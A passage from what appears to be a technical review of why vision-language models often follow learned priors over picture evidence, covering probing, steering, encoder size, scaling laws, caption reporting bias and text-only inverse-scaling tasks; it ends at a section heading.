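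On 293 new pictures, steering with the best settings raised the accuracy of three models by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The largest gain was for InternVL2 8B, where steering corrected 14 of about 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 that had been right. Even this gain is small, especially since the paper reports the best of five layers for each model. But steering with an average over many colours can only push a model away from its usual response, not towards a particular colour, so the small gain doesn't show that the blue was missing.

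Steering also worked best near the beginning of the network. For InternVL2, it helped most at layer 3, before the average crossover at about layer 21, where researchers can observe the outcome. It hardly helped at layers 19 and 26, on either side of that crossover.

### What a successful probe doesn't prove

A probe can find information that the model never uses, or information that didn't come from the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have picked up features that correlate with the colour rather than the colour itself.

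In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B where one object was relative to another, as seen from the camera. Probes could read the correct answer from the model's hidden states for all three directions, and did best for above and below. The researchers then replaced each picture with a plain grey one and asked the same questions.

| Direction | Probe accuracy (%) | Model, real picture (%) | Model, grey picture (%) |
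|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85 | 82 | 49 |
| Above or below | 94 | 59 | 60 |
| In front or behind | 77 | 31 | 45 |

For above and below, the model did as well without the picture as with it. Steering raised its accuracy by 21 points with the picture and by 19 points without it. From the probe and the steering result alone, the researchers could easily have claimed that steering let the model use visual knowledge it already had.

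Liao and colleagues think the probe was detecting the model's tendency to answer "above". That can't be the full explanation, because a tendency that is the same for every question doesn't reveal which questions have "above" as their answer. The probe may have used the names of the objects, since a lamp is more often above a table than below it. It may also have used visual information that the model didn't use. Training the probe on runs with grey pictures would help distinguish these possibilities.

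The model had a different problem with front and behind. With two possible answers, it was right 31 per cent of the time with the picture and 45 per cent without it. It was using the picture but drawing the wrong conclusion, much as Qwen3-VL 32B seemed to do with camera movements, so neither perceptual loss nor a strong prior describes this error well.

Failed probes can mislead too. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns against treating a failed probe as proof that information is absent, citing work in which a probe that averaged over the whole picture failed to detect which colour belonged to which shape, while one that first selected the relevant patches succeeded.

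### How recognising an object triggers the prior

In the *CounterCount* tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, taking the subject's name out of the question made almost no difference to the results. The models must have recognised a parrot, for example, from the picture and then given the usual number for parrots. The term "language bias" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that the words of the question lead the model to the expected answer.

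Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, found the same thing by removing the picture. They used the counting questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark, which ask about "this animal" without naming it. With the altered picture, Qwen3-VL 8B gave the familiar count 76 per cent of the time and InternVL3.5 8B 64 per cent. Without any picture, the rates were 17 and 7 per cent. Answers given without the picture can therefore badly underestimate a model's prior when the question doesn't name the object.

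The model identifies the animal from the picture, but it may have learned from text, from training pictures, or from both that such an animal has four legs. These experiments can't separate the sources, so Alzahrani and colleagues go too far in concluding that the knowledge must come from the vision side.

If recognition triggers the prior, making the subject harder to recognise should help. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by keeping the counted parts sharp and blurring everything else. In a separate test, they warned the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what was there. They also let four models reason before answering.

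| Change | Accuracy on altered pictures (points) | Share of prior answers (points) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | +4.3 | −4.8 | 16 |
| Reason before answering | +3.8 | −3.2 | 4 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | +3.3 | −4.0 | 14 |

All four changes help, but only a little. Even with the warning, the models averaged 53.8 per cent, while people given the same warning scored 97.8 per cent. Blurring does not fully test the idea, because the shape of a leg or feather may still reveal the animal.

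The last row concerns attention, the step in which a token takes in information from other tokens, giving each a weight. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much weight the last token gave to the part of the picture they had altered. This weight was 35 per cent higher before correct answers than before wrong ones in Qwen3-VL 8B, and 20 per cent higher in Gemma 3 4B. Part of that difference may come from the pictures, since when a leg is missing, models make more mistakes and also have less to attend to.

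The gain from increasing attention is better evidence, because it shows that some errors can be corrected with information already in the image tokens. But it is an upper estimate, because the researchers marked the relevant region by hand and chose the best of 12 settings for each model. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) avoid the hand-marking by using the model's own attention in its deep layers to find and highlight the evidence. They report consistent gains for LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

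In *Bigger Is Not Better*, linear probes detected the visual information throughout the language model, even when the answer did not reflect it. The paper offers timing as an explanation, reporting that the prior is already fixed in the early layers, while visual information begins to have an influence only in the middle ones. This fits Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' finding that early steering works best.

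The paper's proposed remedy, VisArb, puts a sparse autoencoder between the vision encoder and the connector, so the language model receives the picture as a few features that correspond to recognisable concepts. According to the paper, this makes models substantially better at recognising conflicts between the picture and the prior, without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks.

One remedy for arbitration failures changes the visual input, not the language model. If the gains hold up, they suggest that the form of the visual information matters as well as its presence. An encoder may preserve a fifth leg in a form that a probe can read but the language model can't easily use.

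### Following the picture when told to ignore it

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing or Knowing?* that telling a model to rely on its prior often doesn't work, though it always should if priors were simply too strong. In one example, the researchers showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image, and asked for the main colour of a watermelon's outer shell. It answered "red". The same model answered "4" when they showed it a horse with an abnormal number of legs and told it to consider only the image.

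Researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 3,049 altered pictures covering colour, size, weight, number and setting. They asked each question twice, telling the model once to use only the image and once to ignore it. A model passed a question if it scored the correct answer above the competing one under both instructions. On average, the models passed 14.7 per cent of the questions.

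They chose the picture's answer 45.7 per cent of the time when told to use the image, and the prior answer 68.9 per cent of the time when told to ignore it. Since there were only two answers to compare, we can work out what happened on each question:

| | Evidence in a picture (%) | Evidence in a sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched answers as instructed | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Followed the evidence both times | 31.0 | 30.5 |
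| Followed the prior both times | 54.2 | 26.1 |

The right-hand column comes from a version that stated the same unusual fact in a sentence instead of showing it in a picture. Models ignored the instruction to disregard the evidence about equally often in both versions, but they stuck to the prior about twice as often when the evidence was in a picture. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem with pictures, because the sentence states the fact outright, whereas the model has to work it out from the image.

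Whether the models follow the picture or their prior also depends on the kind of question. They tended to follow the picture for colour and size, and the prior for number, weight and setting, which a single overall preference for language can't explain.

Li and colleagues also found that they could change the balance with one number. They learned a direction *u* in the hidden states and replaced the component of the last token's hidden state along it:

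*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *c u*

One value of *c* pushed the model towards the picture and another towards the prior. Without any instruction in the prompt, this raised the pass rate from 14.7 to 37.7 per cent, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9. The researchers had to learn the direction using versions of the models already trained to follow such instructions, so the original models may not normally use it as a switch. Still, the result shows that a change inside the language model can correct many of these errors without any change to the encoder.

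### Where the detail really goes missing

Some errors begin with perception. Ding and colleagues tested models on questions about small objects in large pictures, first with at most 256 image tokens and then with many more. The extra tokens raised accuracy from 59 to 83 per cent for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 53 to 70 per cent for InternVL3.5 8B. Letting the models reason didn't help under the 256-token limit, as we would expect if the detail had never reached the language model.

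*Lost in Embeddings* (2025) argues that the connector can also discard visual details that a question depends on when it converts the encoder's output to the language model's format, which limits any reasoning that follows. Encoders themselves capture some changes less reliably than others. In *Sophon* (2026), probes on several encoders identified movement and changes in size 97 to 100 per cent of the time but rotation only 57 to 78 per cent.

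Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that vision-language models often do no better than chance on tasks that depend heavily on vision. Their probes found nearly as much of the relevant information at every layer of the full model as in the vision encoder alone, so the researchers attribute the failures to the language model's ability to interpret visual information rather than to perceptual loss. One of their six tasks, finding the point in a picture that corresponds to a marked point, has no usual answer, so a language model can evidently fail to use visual information even when no familiar fact competes with it.

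Counting legs is the hardest case to classify. Three studies looked for the true count in models answering questions about Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, and got very different results:

| Method | Models | How often the true count appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the picture from the image tokens (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Qwen3.5 4B, Gemma 4 E2B | 93 to 98% of redrawn animals |
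| Train a probe on the last token (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B | 50 to 62% of answers that followed the prior |
| Have the model draw a box around each part (Ding and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B | 29 and 5% of questions |

The pictures and models differ somewhat, and so does the meaning of "appeared". Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw ordinary photographs from the language model's final image tokens, then gave it the tokens for altered animals. The generator had never trained on altered pictures, so it is unlikely to have invented the extra legs it drew. This is strong evidence that the legs reached the language model, even though the models answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly. It doesn't show that the model had counted the legs, because a program can copy an outline with five legs without representing the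 number five.

The probe comes closer to testing whether the model formed a count. Zhou and colleagues looked for errors in which the probe gave the true number a probability above 50 per cent at some middle layer where it was also very accurate on new examples. They found this in half of the smaller model's prior-following errors and nearly two-thirds of the larger model's. In the rest, the model may never have formed a clear count, or the probe may have missed it.

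The box test is the most demanding, because the model has to produce the evidence itself. Ding and colleagues classify 69 per cent of Qwen3-VL 8B's answers and 89 per cent of InternVL3.5 8B's as failures to see, because both the boxes and the answer were wrong. They classify only 27 and 4 per cent, respectively, as failures to use what the model saw. These figures probably overstate how often the models fail to see, because the same language model decides how many boxes to draw. A prior that makes it answer "four" could also make it stop after four boxes.

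Even so, models do lose some visual information. Giving Qwen3-VL 8B more image tokens raised its share of correct box counts from 29 to 44 per cent, but its share of correct answers rose only from 4 to 8 per cent. When the researchers put the model's own boxes before the question, it answered 30 per cent correctly. This didn't help InternVL3.5 8B, whose boxes were mostly wrong.

A model must also turn the legs it sees into a number before it can weigh them against the prior. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports that models can compare quantities that they can't count. They can tell to some extent which group is larger but fail to convert that into the right number word. Such a model has received the visual detail but has no other number to weigh against "four", so it easily defaults to the prior.

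### What changes inside larger models

The arbitration account doesn't by itself predict inverse scaling. Larger models would do worse only if the prior grew stronger faster than their use of the picture did, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' colour test, the picture's answer overtakes the expected one earlier in the larger versions of two families. This crossover moves from 66 to 37 per cent of the way through the layers in InternVL2, and from 71 to 57 per cent in Qwen2-VL. These are also the two families whose larger models follow the picture more often. In LLaVA-1.5, where size makes little difference to the answers, the crossover moves later, from 42 to 52 per cent.

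Ding and colleagues took pairs of original and altered pictures for which a model had drawn different numbers of boxes, and checked whether its answer also changed. The answer changed in 11 per cent of pairs for Qwen3-VL 8B and 20 per cent for the 32B model. The two figures cover different pairs, because each model's own boxes determine which pairs count, but they provide no evidence that the larger model makes less use of what it detects.

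In all three model families that Li and colleagues tested, the larger model had a wider gap between its pass rate with sentences and its pass rate with pictures. In Qwen3.5, the gap grew from 18 points at 4B to 56 at 9B. The larger models may have got worse with pictures, or they may have improved more with sentences. Either way, the results suggest that a better language model doesn't automatically become equally good at using images.

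Questions about front and behind show the clearest link to inverse scaling. Liao and colleagues tested 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and found that the tendency to reverse the answer emerges as models within a family get larger. On such questions, a small model that guesses can score higher than a larger one that detects the depth in the picture but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

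## Is the vision side of large models undertrained?

The vision side is probably undertrained in one respect. Training captions seldom mention counts, positions or what is absent from a picture, and making a model larger doesn't reliably make up for this. There is much less evidence that vision encoders are too small, that freezing their weights does harm, or that models need far more images to answer questions well. A weak vision side would mostly limit how much large models improve on small ones, and it can cause inverse scaling only in combination with a stronger prior.

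When Padlewski and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the vision modality might be "heavily undertrained", they didn't say what they meant. The word could mean at least four things, which lead to different predictions:

| Possible meaning | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The encoder has too few parameters | A larger encoder helps, especially with a large language model |
| Training included too few images | More images help at the same model size, and larger models need ever more of them |
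| Developers froze the encoder during joint training | Families with frozen encoders gain less from size |
| Captions leave out visual detail | Certain skills stay weak at every size until developers add data about them |

### The encoder's shrinking share

In most families, the language model grows much faster than the vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's 4B, 12B and 27B models share one encoder with 417 million parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists an encoder of 300 million parameters for the 2B and 4B models and one of 400 million for all the others, up to 235B. InternVL3.5 is an exception, with an encoder of about 0.3 billion parameters up to the 14B and 30B-A3B models and one of 5.5 billion for the 38B and 241B.

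The table shows the encoder's share of all parameters, calculated from these figures, beside the BLINK scores that Saxena and colleagues measured. The shares for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are approximate because the published sizes are rounded.

| Model | Encoder parameters (billions) | Share of the model (%) | BLINK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 9.7 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4 | 3.4 | 53.7 |
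| Gemma 3 27B | 0.4 | 1.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.3 | 15 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.3 | 7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.4 | 5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.4 | 1.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 68.8 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.3 | 7 | 46.7 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 0.3 | 2 | 49.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 5.5 | 14 | 55.3 |
| InternVL3.5 241B-A28B | 5.5 | 2.3 | 57.9 |

A share of 1.5 per cent sounds negligible, but it understates how much work the encoder does. In Gemma 3, the encoder processes 4,096 patches per picture, and averaging then reduces its output to 256 image tokens. Processing one vector takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so for each picture the encoder performs about

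4,096 × 0.417 billion ≈ 1.7 trillion

multiplications. The 27B model's language model has 25.6 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, so it performs about

256 × 25.6 billion ≈ 6.6 trillion

on the same picture. The encoder therefore does about 21 per cent of the work in the 27B model, and about 68 per cent in the 4B model. Most of the rest is also visual processing in a sense, because the image tokens pass through every layer of the language model. The "vision side" isn't only the encoder.

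### BLINK scores as natural experiments

The 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 use the same vision encoder weights, but the 27B model scores 13.8 points higher on BLINK. Since it answers more questions correctly from the same image vectors, the encoder can't be the reason the 4B model scores only 43.6 per cent.

InternVL3.5 provides some evidence for larger encoders. It gains 2.8 points from 4B to 14B, where the encoder size is unchanged, and 5.8 points from 14B to 38B, where both the encoder and the language model grow. On the larger set of MMMU questions, which depend more on university knowledge, the same two steps add 3.7 and 3.6 points. We would expect this pattern if the larger encoder helped mainly with perception. But Qwen3-VL doesn't show the same pattern. Its BLINK score rises by 11.7 points from 2B to 4B, where the encoder size is unchanged, then falls by half a point from 4B to 8B,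 the only step at which the encoder grows.

None of these comparisons isolates the encoder. Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens and the 4B model on 4 trillion, so the larger model's gain may come from more data as well as more parameters. The developers of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 trained the encoder together with each language model, so two encoders of the same size can have different weights. The InternVL3.5 scores also differ so much from the developers' own scores that a three-point gap is hard to trust.

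Saxena and colleagues also sorted their 375 cases of inverse scaling by encoder. In 271 of them the two models have encoders of the same size, and in 104 the sizes differ. That split partly reflects how many pairs of each kind there are, since 27 of the 47 pairs have equal encoders. We can work out the rates from the published counts:

| | Equal encoders: cases per 100 comparisons | Different encoders: cases per 100 comparisons |
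|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.9 | – |
| Molmo 2 (one pair) | 9.0 | – |
| All four families | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Reversals are about twice as common when the larger model doesn't have a larger encoder. This fits the idea that encoders are too small, but differences in total model size could also explain it. Models with different encoders tend to differ more in total size, and reversals are rarer when that difference is large, whatever the encoder.

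A large encoder doesn't prevent reversals. In all 50 InternVL3.5 cases where the two models had different encoders, the losing model's encoder was nearly 20 times as large. The 38B and 241B models both use the 5.5-billion-parameter encoder, yet the 241B loses to the 38B by five or more questions on five MMT-Bench subtasks, including image retrieval and cross-image matching. It also did badly on MuirBench's questions about several images. The 241B model seems to have trouble with several images at once, which a shortage of encoder parameters doesn't explain.

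### Changing one part at a time

A better test is to build models that differ in only one part. In *Robin*, Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025) combined five language models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) with four vision encoders (86 million to 1 billion) and trained all 20 combinations with the same method.

On six standard benchmarks, average score showed no clear relationship with encoder size and rose only slightly with language model size. If small encoders limited large language models, a bigger encoder should have helped the 12B model in particular, but it had no clear benefit.

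Roger and colleagues suspected the benchmarks, partly because 9 of the 100 questions they checked in one had wrong reference answers, so they wrote 104 open-ended questions and asked people which of two models' answers they preferred. With the 12B language model, ratings rose with each increase in encoder size. Ratings also rose with language model size, most between the two smallest models (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters). Larger encoders may therefore help in ways that short-answer tests don't detect. However, the human ratings varied a lot, AI judging showed no consistent benefit from larger encoders, and the models were weak by current standards.

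*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds little difference between modern encoders of similar size. With the same language model and image resolution, the version of Google's SigLIP 2 encoder with about 400 million parameters averages 55.0 over 11 benchmarks, and the 300-million version averages 54.5.

Some models have no encoder. The 12B version of Gemma 4, for example, feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), it scores between 0.53 and 0.76 on a measure of visual information gain, depending on the version and settings, while models with encoders score between 0.65 and 0.82. With the same number of image tokens, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, scores 0.20 higher. The encoder seems to help, although these two models also have different language models. But if a model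 with no encoder can come this close, a small encoder share doesn't by itself mean that a model has poor vision.

In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) shrank the language model from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion, while keeping the type of encoder, the connector and the training data fixed. Performance tended to fall more on tasks that depended more on seeing the picture, although we might expect a smaller language model to lose knowledge and reasoning first. It fell by 48 per cent on locating objects and by 38 per cent on judging which pictures look alike, but only modestly on school science and general questions about photographs.

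Visual tasks can require reasoning too, so Endo and Yeung-Levy split the work between two models. The first described the details of the image that were relevant to the question, and the second, a text-only language model, used that description to answer. Shrinking only the first model lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on the kinds of task used in training and 7 points on a separate benchmark. This was often as harmful as shrinking only the second model.

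Much of the visual perception therefore happens in the language model. That agrees with the evidence that visual details often reach the language model without affecting its answer. It also counts against a simple version of Padlewski and colleagues' guess, that the ability to see stays the same as the language model grows, because at least up to 8 billion parameters, a larger language model makes better use of the same kind of encoder. The experiment doesn't cover models from about 8 billion parameters upwards, where most of the puzzling reversals occur. Writing notes also takes skill, so some of the apparent loss of perception may be a loss of the ability to describe.

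### Frozen weights and small pictures

Google tuned Gemma 3's encoder on visual assistant tasks and then froze it while training the language models. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, all the parts were trained together. If freezing did serious harm, Gemma 3 should benefit less from size or show more reversals, but it gains more on BLINK between 4B and 27B than Qwen3-VL does between 4B and 235B, and its reversal rate is slightly lower than that of the pairs with equal encoders in the other two families.

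Larger Gemma 3 models give more prior answers, while larger Gemma 4 models give fewer. Freezing can't explain this difference either, because Google also froze the encoder during Gemma 4's pretraining, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). However, Gemma 4's smallest models have an encoder with 150 million parameters, while most of the larger ones have an encoder with 550 million. Encoder size could therefore explain part of the difference between the generations, as could Google's other changes.

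Picture resolution matters much more than freezing seems to. In an experiment with a 2B Gemma model, Google raised the resolution from 256 to 896 pixels a side while keeping 256 image tokens. The score on questions about scanned documents rose from 31.9 to 59.8. Even 896 pixels can be too few for a dense page, so Gemma 3 can also cut a picture into pieces and encode each one separately. This had a large effect on InfoVQA, a test about infographics:

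| InfoVQA score | Resized picture only | With separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.1 | 57.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 | 76.4 |

The encoder has the same weights in all four cases, so the missing information was lost when the software shrank the picture, not because of training. With the extra pieces, the 4B model nearly matches a 27B model that lacks them. But the 27B model still beats the 4B when both get only the resized picture, so poor visual input held the larger model back without making it worse than the smaller one.

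### Do images need more data than text?

The published token counts give only a rough idea of how many images models train on. Gemma 3's totals, from 4 trillion tokens at 4B to 14 trillion at 27B, count text and images together. Qwen3-VL trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens after Alibaba attached the vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. That figure also includes text-only data, so it is an upper limit on the image-text data. If every size followed the same schedule, the 2B model had about 1,100 tokens per parameter and the 235B model had about 9.

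The encoders have already had a lot of training, though. Most of the Qwen3-VL encoders started from the 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2, which Google trained on 40 billion image-text examples. That would be about 10 trillion patches at the encoder's lowest resolution, which uses 256 patches per image. More data may do little to improve answers to ordinary questions. In *Let ViT Speak* (2026), scores on visual questions and captions rose as the training data for a new encoder grew from 1 billion to 4 billion samples, but hardly changed from 4 billion to 8 billion.

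Whether a larger model needs disproportionately more images is a question for scaling laws. For a given amount of computation *C*, researchers can look for the best model size *N* and the best number of training tokens *D*. They usually find that

*N* ∝ *C*^*a* and *D* ∝ *C*^*b*, where *a* + *b* = 1

so the best amount of data grows with model size as *N*^(*b*/*a*). A higher *b* means that a larger model needs more data for its size.

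The strongest evidence that images need more data comes from *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which reports *b* = 0.53 for text and 0.63 for images in dense models trained from scratch. By these figures, a model 100 times larger needs about 180 times as much text and 2,500 times as many image tokens. The ratio of image tokens to text it needs grows about 14-fold, or about 51-fold for a model 1,000 times larger. Developers would have to undertrain the vision side or overtrain the language side, as Padlewski and colleagues' guess implies.

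There are two reasons not to apply this directly to visual questions. First, the paper's measure of visual learning is how well the model generates images, which requires far more detail than saying what colour a hat is. Second, the imbalance is much smaller in mixture-of-experts models, where *b* is 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, so the relative need for images grows only about fivefold when the active parameters grow 100-fold. The result still has some relevance to answering questions, because generating and interpreting images used largely the same sub-networks within a mixture-of-experts model.

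*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that only produce text, which is closer to the case that matters here. They trained mixture-of-experts models without a separate encoder on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion image-text tokens. For text, *b* was about 0.35. For image-text data, it rose from 0.31 to 0.38 as they increased the proportion of such data. A model 100 times larger would need about 12 times as much text and 8 to 16 times as much image-text data. On these figures, learning from images doesn't take an especially large amount of data when the task is to produce text.

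Even if images were scarce, adding text wouldn't necessarily weaken visual understanding. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models on a fixed 50 billion tokens of vision data and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Scores on visual understanding rose with each increase in text, including on tasks chosen to depend mainly on vision. These gains may not reflect better vision, because a stronger prior also raises scores on ordinary pictures.

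*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) found that training on text does very little to help models predict the captions of new images. It estimated that a text token was worth only 0.013 of a caption token, so 100 billion tokens of text would help about as much as 1.3 billion tokens of captions. Extra text didn't make the predictions worse, though, and larger models predicted captions better throughout the range tested, from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters.

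Liew and colleagues also tested the usual practice of adding images late, after training on text. With the same total amount of data, adding images late gave better caption predictions but worse text predictions than mixing them in from the start. The advantage for captions shrank roughly with the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger would have only a tenth of it, and it didn't appear on visual benchmarks. Adding images late therefore doesn't seem to cause weak vision.

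### What captions leave out

A model can learn from a caption only the details the caption mentions. People who caption a photograph of a football crowd write "at the game today!", not "37 people standing behind a field". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. Speakers normally say what is informative and leave out what is obvious or irrelevant, so captions rarely mention counts, positions or absences, such as the lack of parrots in a picture of a cat and a dog.

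Kamath and colleagues searched four datasets for words such as "left of" and "before", then checked samples by hand to see how often the word described something visible in the picture. The table gives their estimates.

| Share of examples (%) | Positions | Counts | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (paid annotators) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
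| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 per cent of LAION captions. Colour is also easier to learn because it carries over from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. A model can therefore learn what yellow looks like even if people seldom write "yellow banana". This fits the results on counterfactual images, where models follow the picture far more often for colours than for numbers of legs.

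To see whether scale repairs the gap, Kamath and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. Many vision encoders come from this kind of training. These are the scores of the smallest and largest versions:

| Accuracy (%) | Smallest | Largest | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 30.6 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Negation | 11.5 | 12.7 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 43.4 | 59.0 | 11.1 |
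| Before or after | 58.5 | 52.0 | 50.0 |

Counting, the skill that web captions mention most, is the only one that improves much with scale. Results were similar across 32 models trained on different amounts of data, up to 2 billion image-text pairs. Scores on negation are below chance at both sizes because the models tend to ignore the word "not".

The paper's title slightly overstates the case for models that answer in text. From 7B to 13B, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.6 to 61.7 per cent on positions, so a larger language model helped with one of the neglected skills. Its scores barely changed on counting and on before and after, and fell from 33.4 to 28.4 per cent on negation. This reversal comes from a single pair of models.

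Kamath and colleagues also tested whether adding the missing kinds of data helps, by giving LLaVA-1.5 13B extra training on about 26,000 examples. When 39 per cent of these involved counting, the model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same amount of ordinary data, with 7 per cent counting, raised it only to 50.7. The improvement is modest, but it supports the idea that missing information in the data is part of the cause. Annotators can supply some of this information if asked. When the researchers asked them to mention absences, 52 of 100 captions did so, compared with 2 of 100 under COCO's original instructions.

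Developers have been filling this gap in recent models. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba used an earlier model to rewrite web captions with more detail about objects and their layout, and added data for locating and counting things. But machine-written captions have problems too. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of which GPT-4 wrote, 12.4 per cent of examples contained counting words, but only about half of those described a real, visible count. Many of the rest were wrong, and models trained on them can learn the same errors.

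### A ceiling or a decline?

If a small and a large model have equally weak vision, each can make out a given detail in the same proportion of pictures. On a question without a usual answer, such as which way a camera moved, both must guess in the remaining cases. Their scores will be about the same, so weak vision alone limits accuracy but doesn't make the larger model score lower than the smaller one.

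A prior changes this. Imagine a question with *m* options about a counterfactual image. When the small model can't make out the detail, it guesses at random. The large model knows what is usual, so it gives the prior answer, which is always wrong here. Their accuracies are

small model: *v* + (1 − *v*)/*m*

large model: *v*

If *v* is 0.4 and there are four options, the small model scores 55 per cent and the large one 40 per cent, even though the large model extracts just as much information from the picture and never overrides it. On ordinary pictures, the same behaviour gives the large model a perfect score, while the small model still scores 55 per cent.

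Weak vision can therefore contribute to inverse scaling, but its effect is limited. If both models make out the detail in 90 per cent of pictures, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points. If the question has no options and a random guess is almost never right, the gap nearly vanishes, and the large model gives more prior answers in place of other errors. Endo and Yeung-Levy's results suggest that the large model may also see better. In the example with four options, it would outscore the small one if it made out the detail in more than 55 per cent of pictures.

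Some results from Vo and colleagues' benchmark are roughly what we would expect if a stronger prior filled in details that neither the smaller nor the larger model could make out. From Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 72B, prior answers mostly replaced other errors, and accuracy fell only slightly.

Undertrained vision does not explain InternVL3.5 38B's errors on diagrams. The model read composition arrows very well when the boxes held only initials, but it did worse than the 2B model when the arrows contradicted what familiar names suggested. Since it could already read the arrows, better vision training would have had little to improve.

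## What causes inverse scaling in text-only models, and do the same causes act on images?

Where larger text-only models have done worse than smaller ones, the main causes are that a strong habit from training overrides the prompt or that the model does an easier task resembling the real one. Both causes probably act on images too. The easier-task explanation fits some of the strongest visual reversals better than the guess that expectations learned from text override the image, and it allows for accuracy to recover in still larger models. Long answers and long reasoning can also lower accuracy, but little evidence suggests that they explain why small vision-language models sometimes beat large ones.

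### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the evidence on text comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that began in 2022. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models got worse with size. The organisers then tried the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to guard against quirks of one model family. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that 11 of the 99 entries won a third prize of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000, largely because no entrant convincingly showed that the failures would matter in practice.

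The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, and these answers matched the official ones at least 98 per cent of the time. This check was important because an easy test with reversed labels would almost certainly show inverse scaling.

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks under four likely causes.

Strong priors are one cause of inverse scaling. Training makes some word sequences so probable that the model produces them even when the prompt asks for something else. In the Memo Trap task, the prompt asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models chose "fonder" instead of "heavy" more often than smaller models did.

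One cause of inverse scaling is unwanted imitation. People make mistakes in writing, and a model that predicts human text well will predict the mistakes too. Modus Tollens is the only winning task attributed to this cause. Its premises are that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must judge whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The inference is valid, but people often get this kind wrong. Small models scored near 100 per cent and large ones near zero. However, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model could get full marks by always answering yes.

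A model may do an easier task, called a **distractor task**, in place of the one in the prompt. In a typical NeQA question, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A very small model answers at random. A larger one has learned that a beagle is a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it picks "dog" with high confidence.

**Misleading examples.** Prompts often include a few solved examples, which may all share a pattern that the real question breaks. In Hindsight Neglect, each of ten examples describes a bet and asks whether taking it was the right decision. Every good bet happens to win and every bad one to lose. In the final question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. The bet is worth

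0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

dollars on average, so taking it was a mistake, but David wins. Larger models learn from the examples to judge a bet by its result and answer that David was right.

These causes are hypotheses, based mostly on what the tasks have in common. "Larger" also has a broader meaning here than in most of the visual studies, because McKenzie and colleagues rank models by the computation used in training, which grows with the amount of data as well as the number of parameters.

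### Most of the trends turned round

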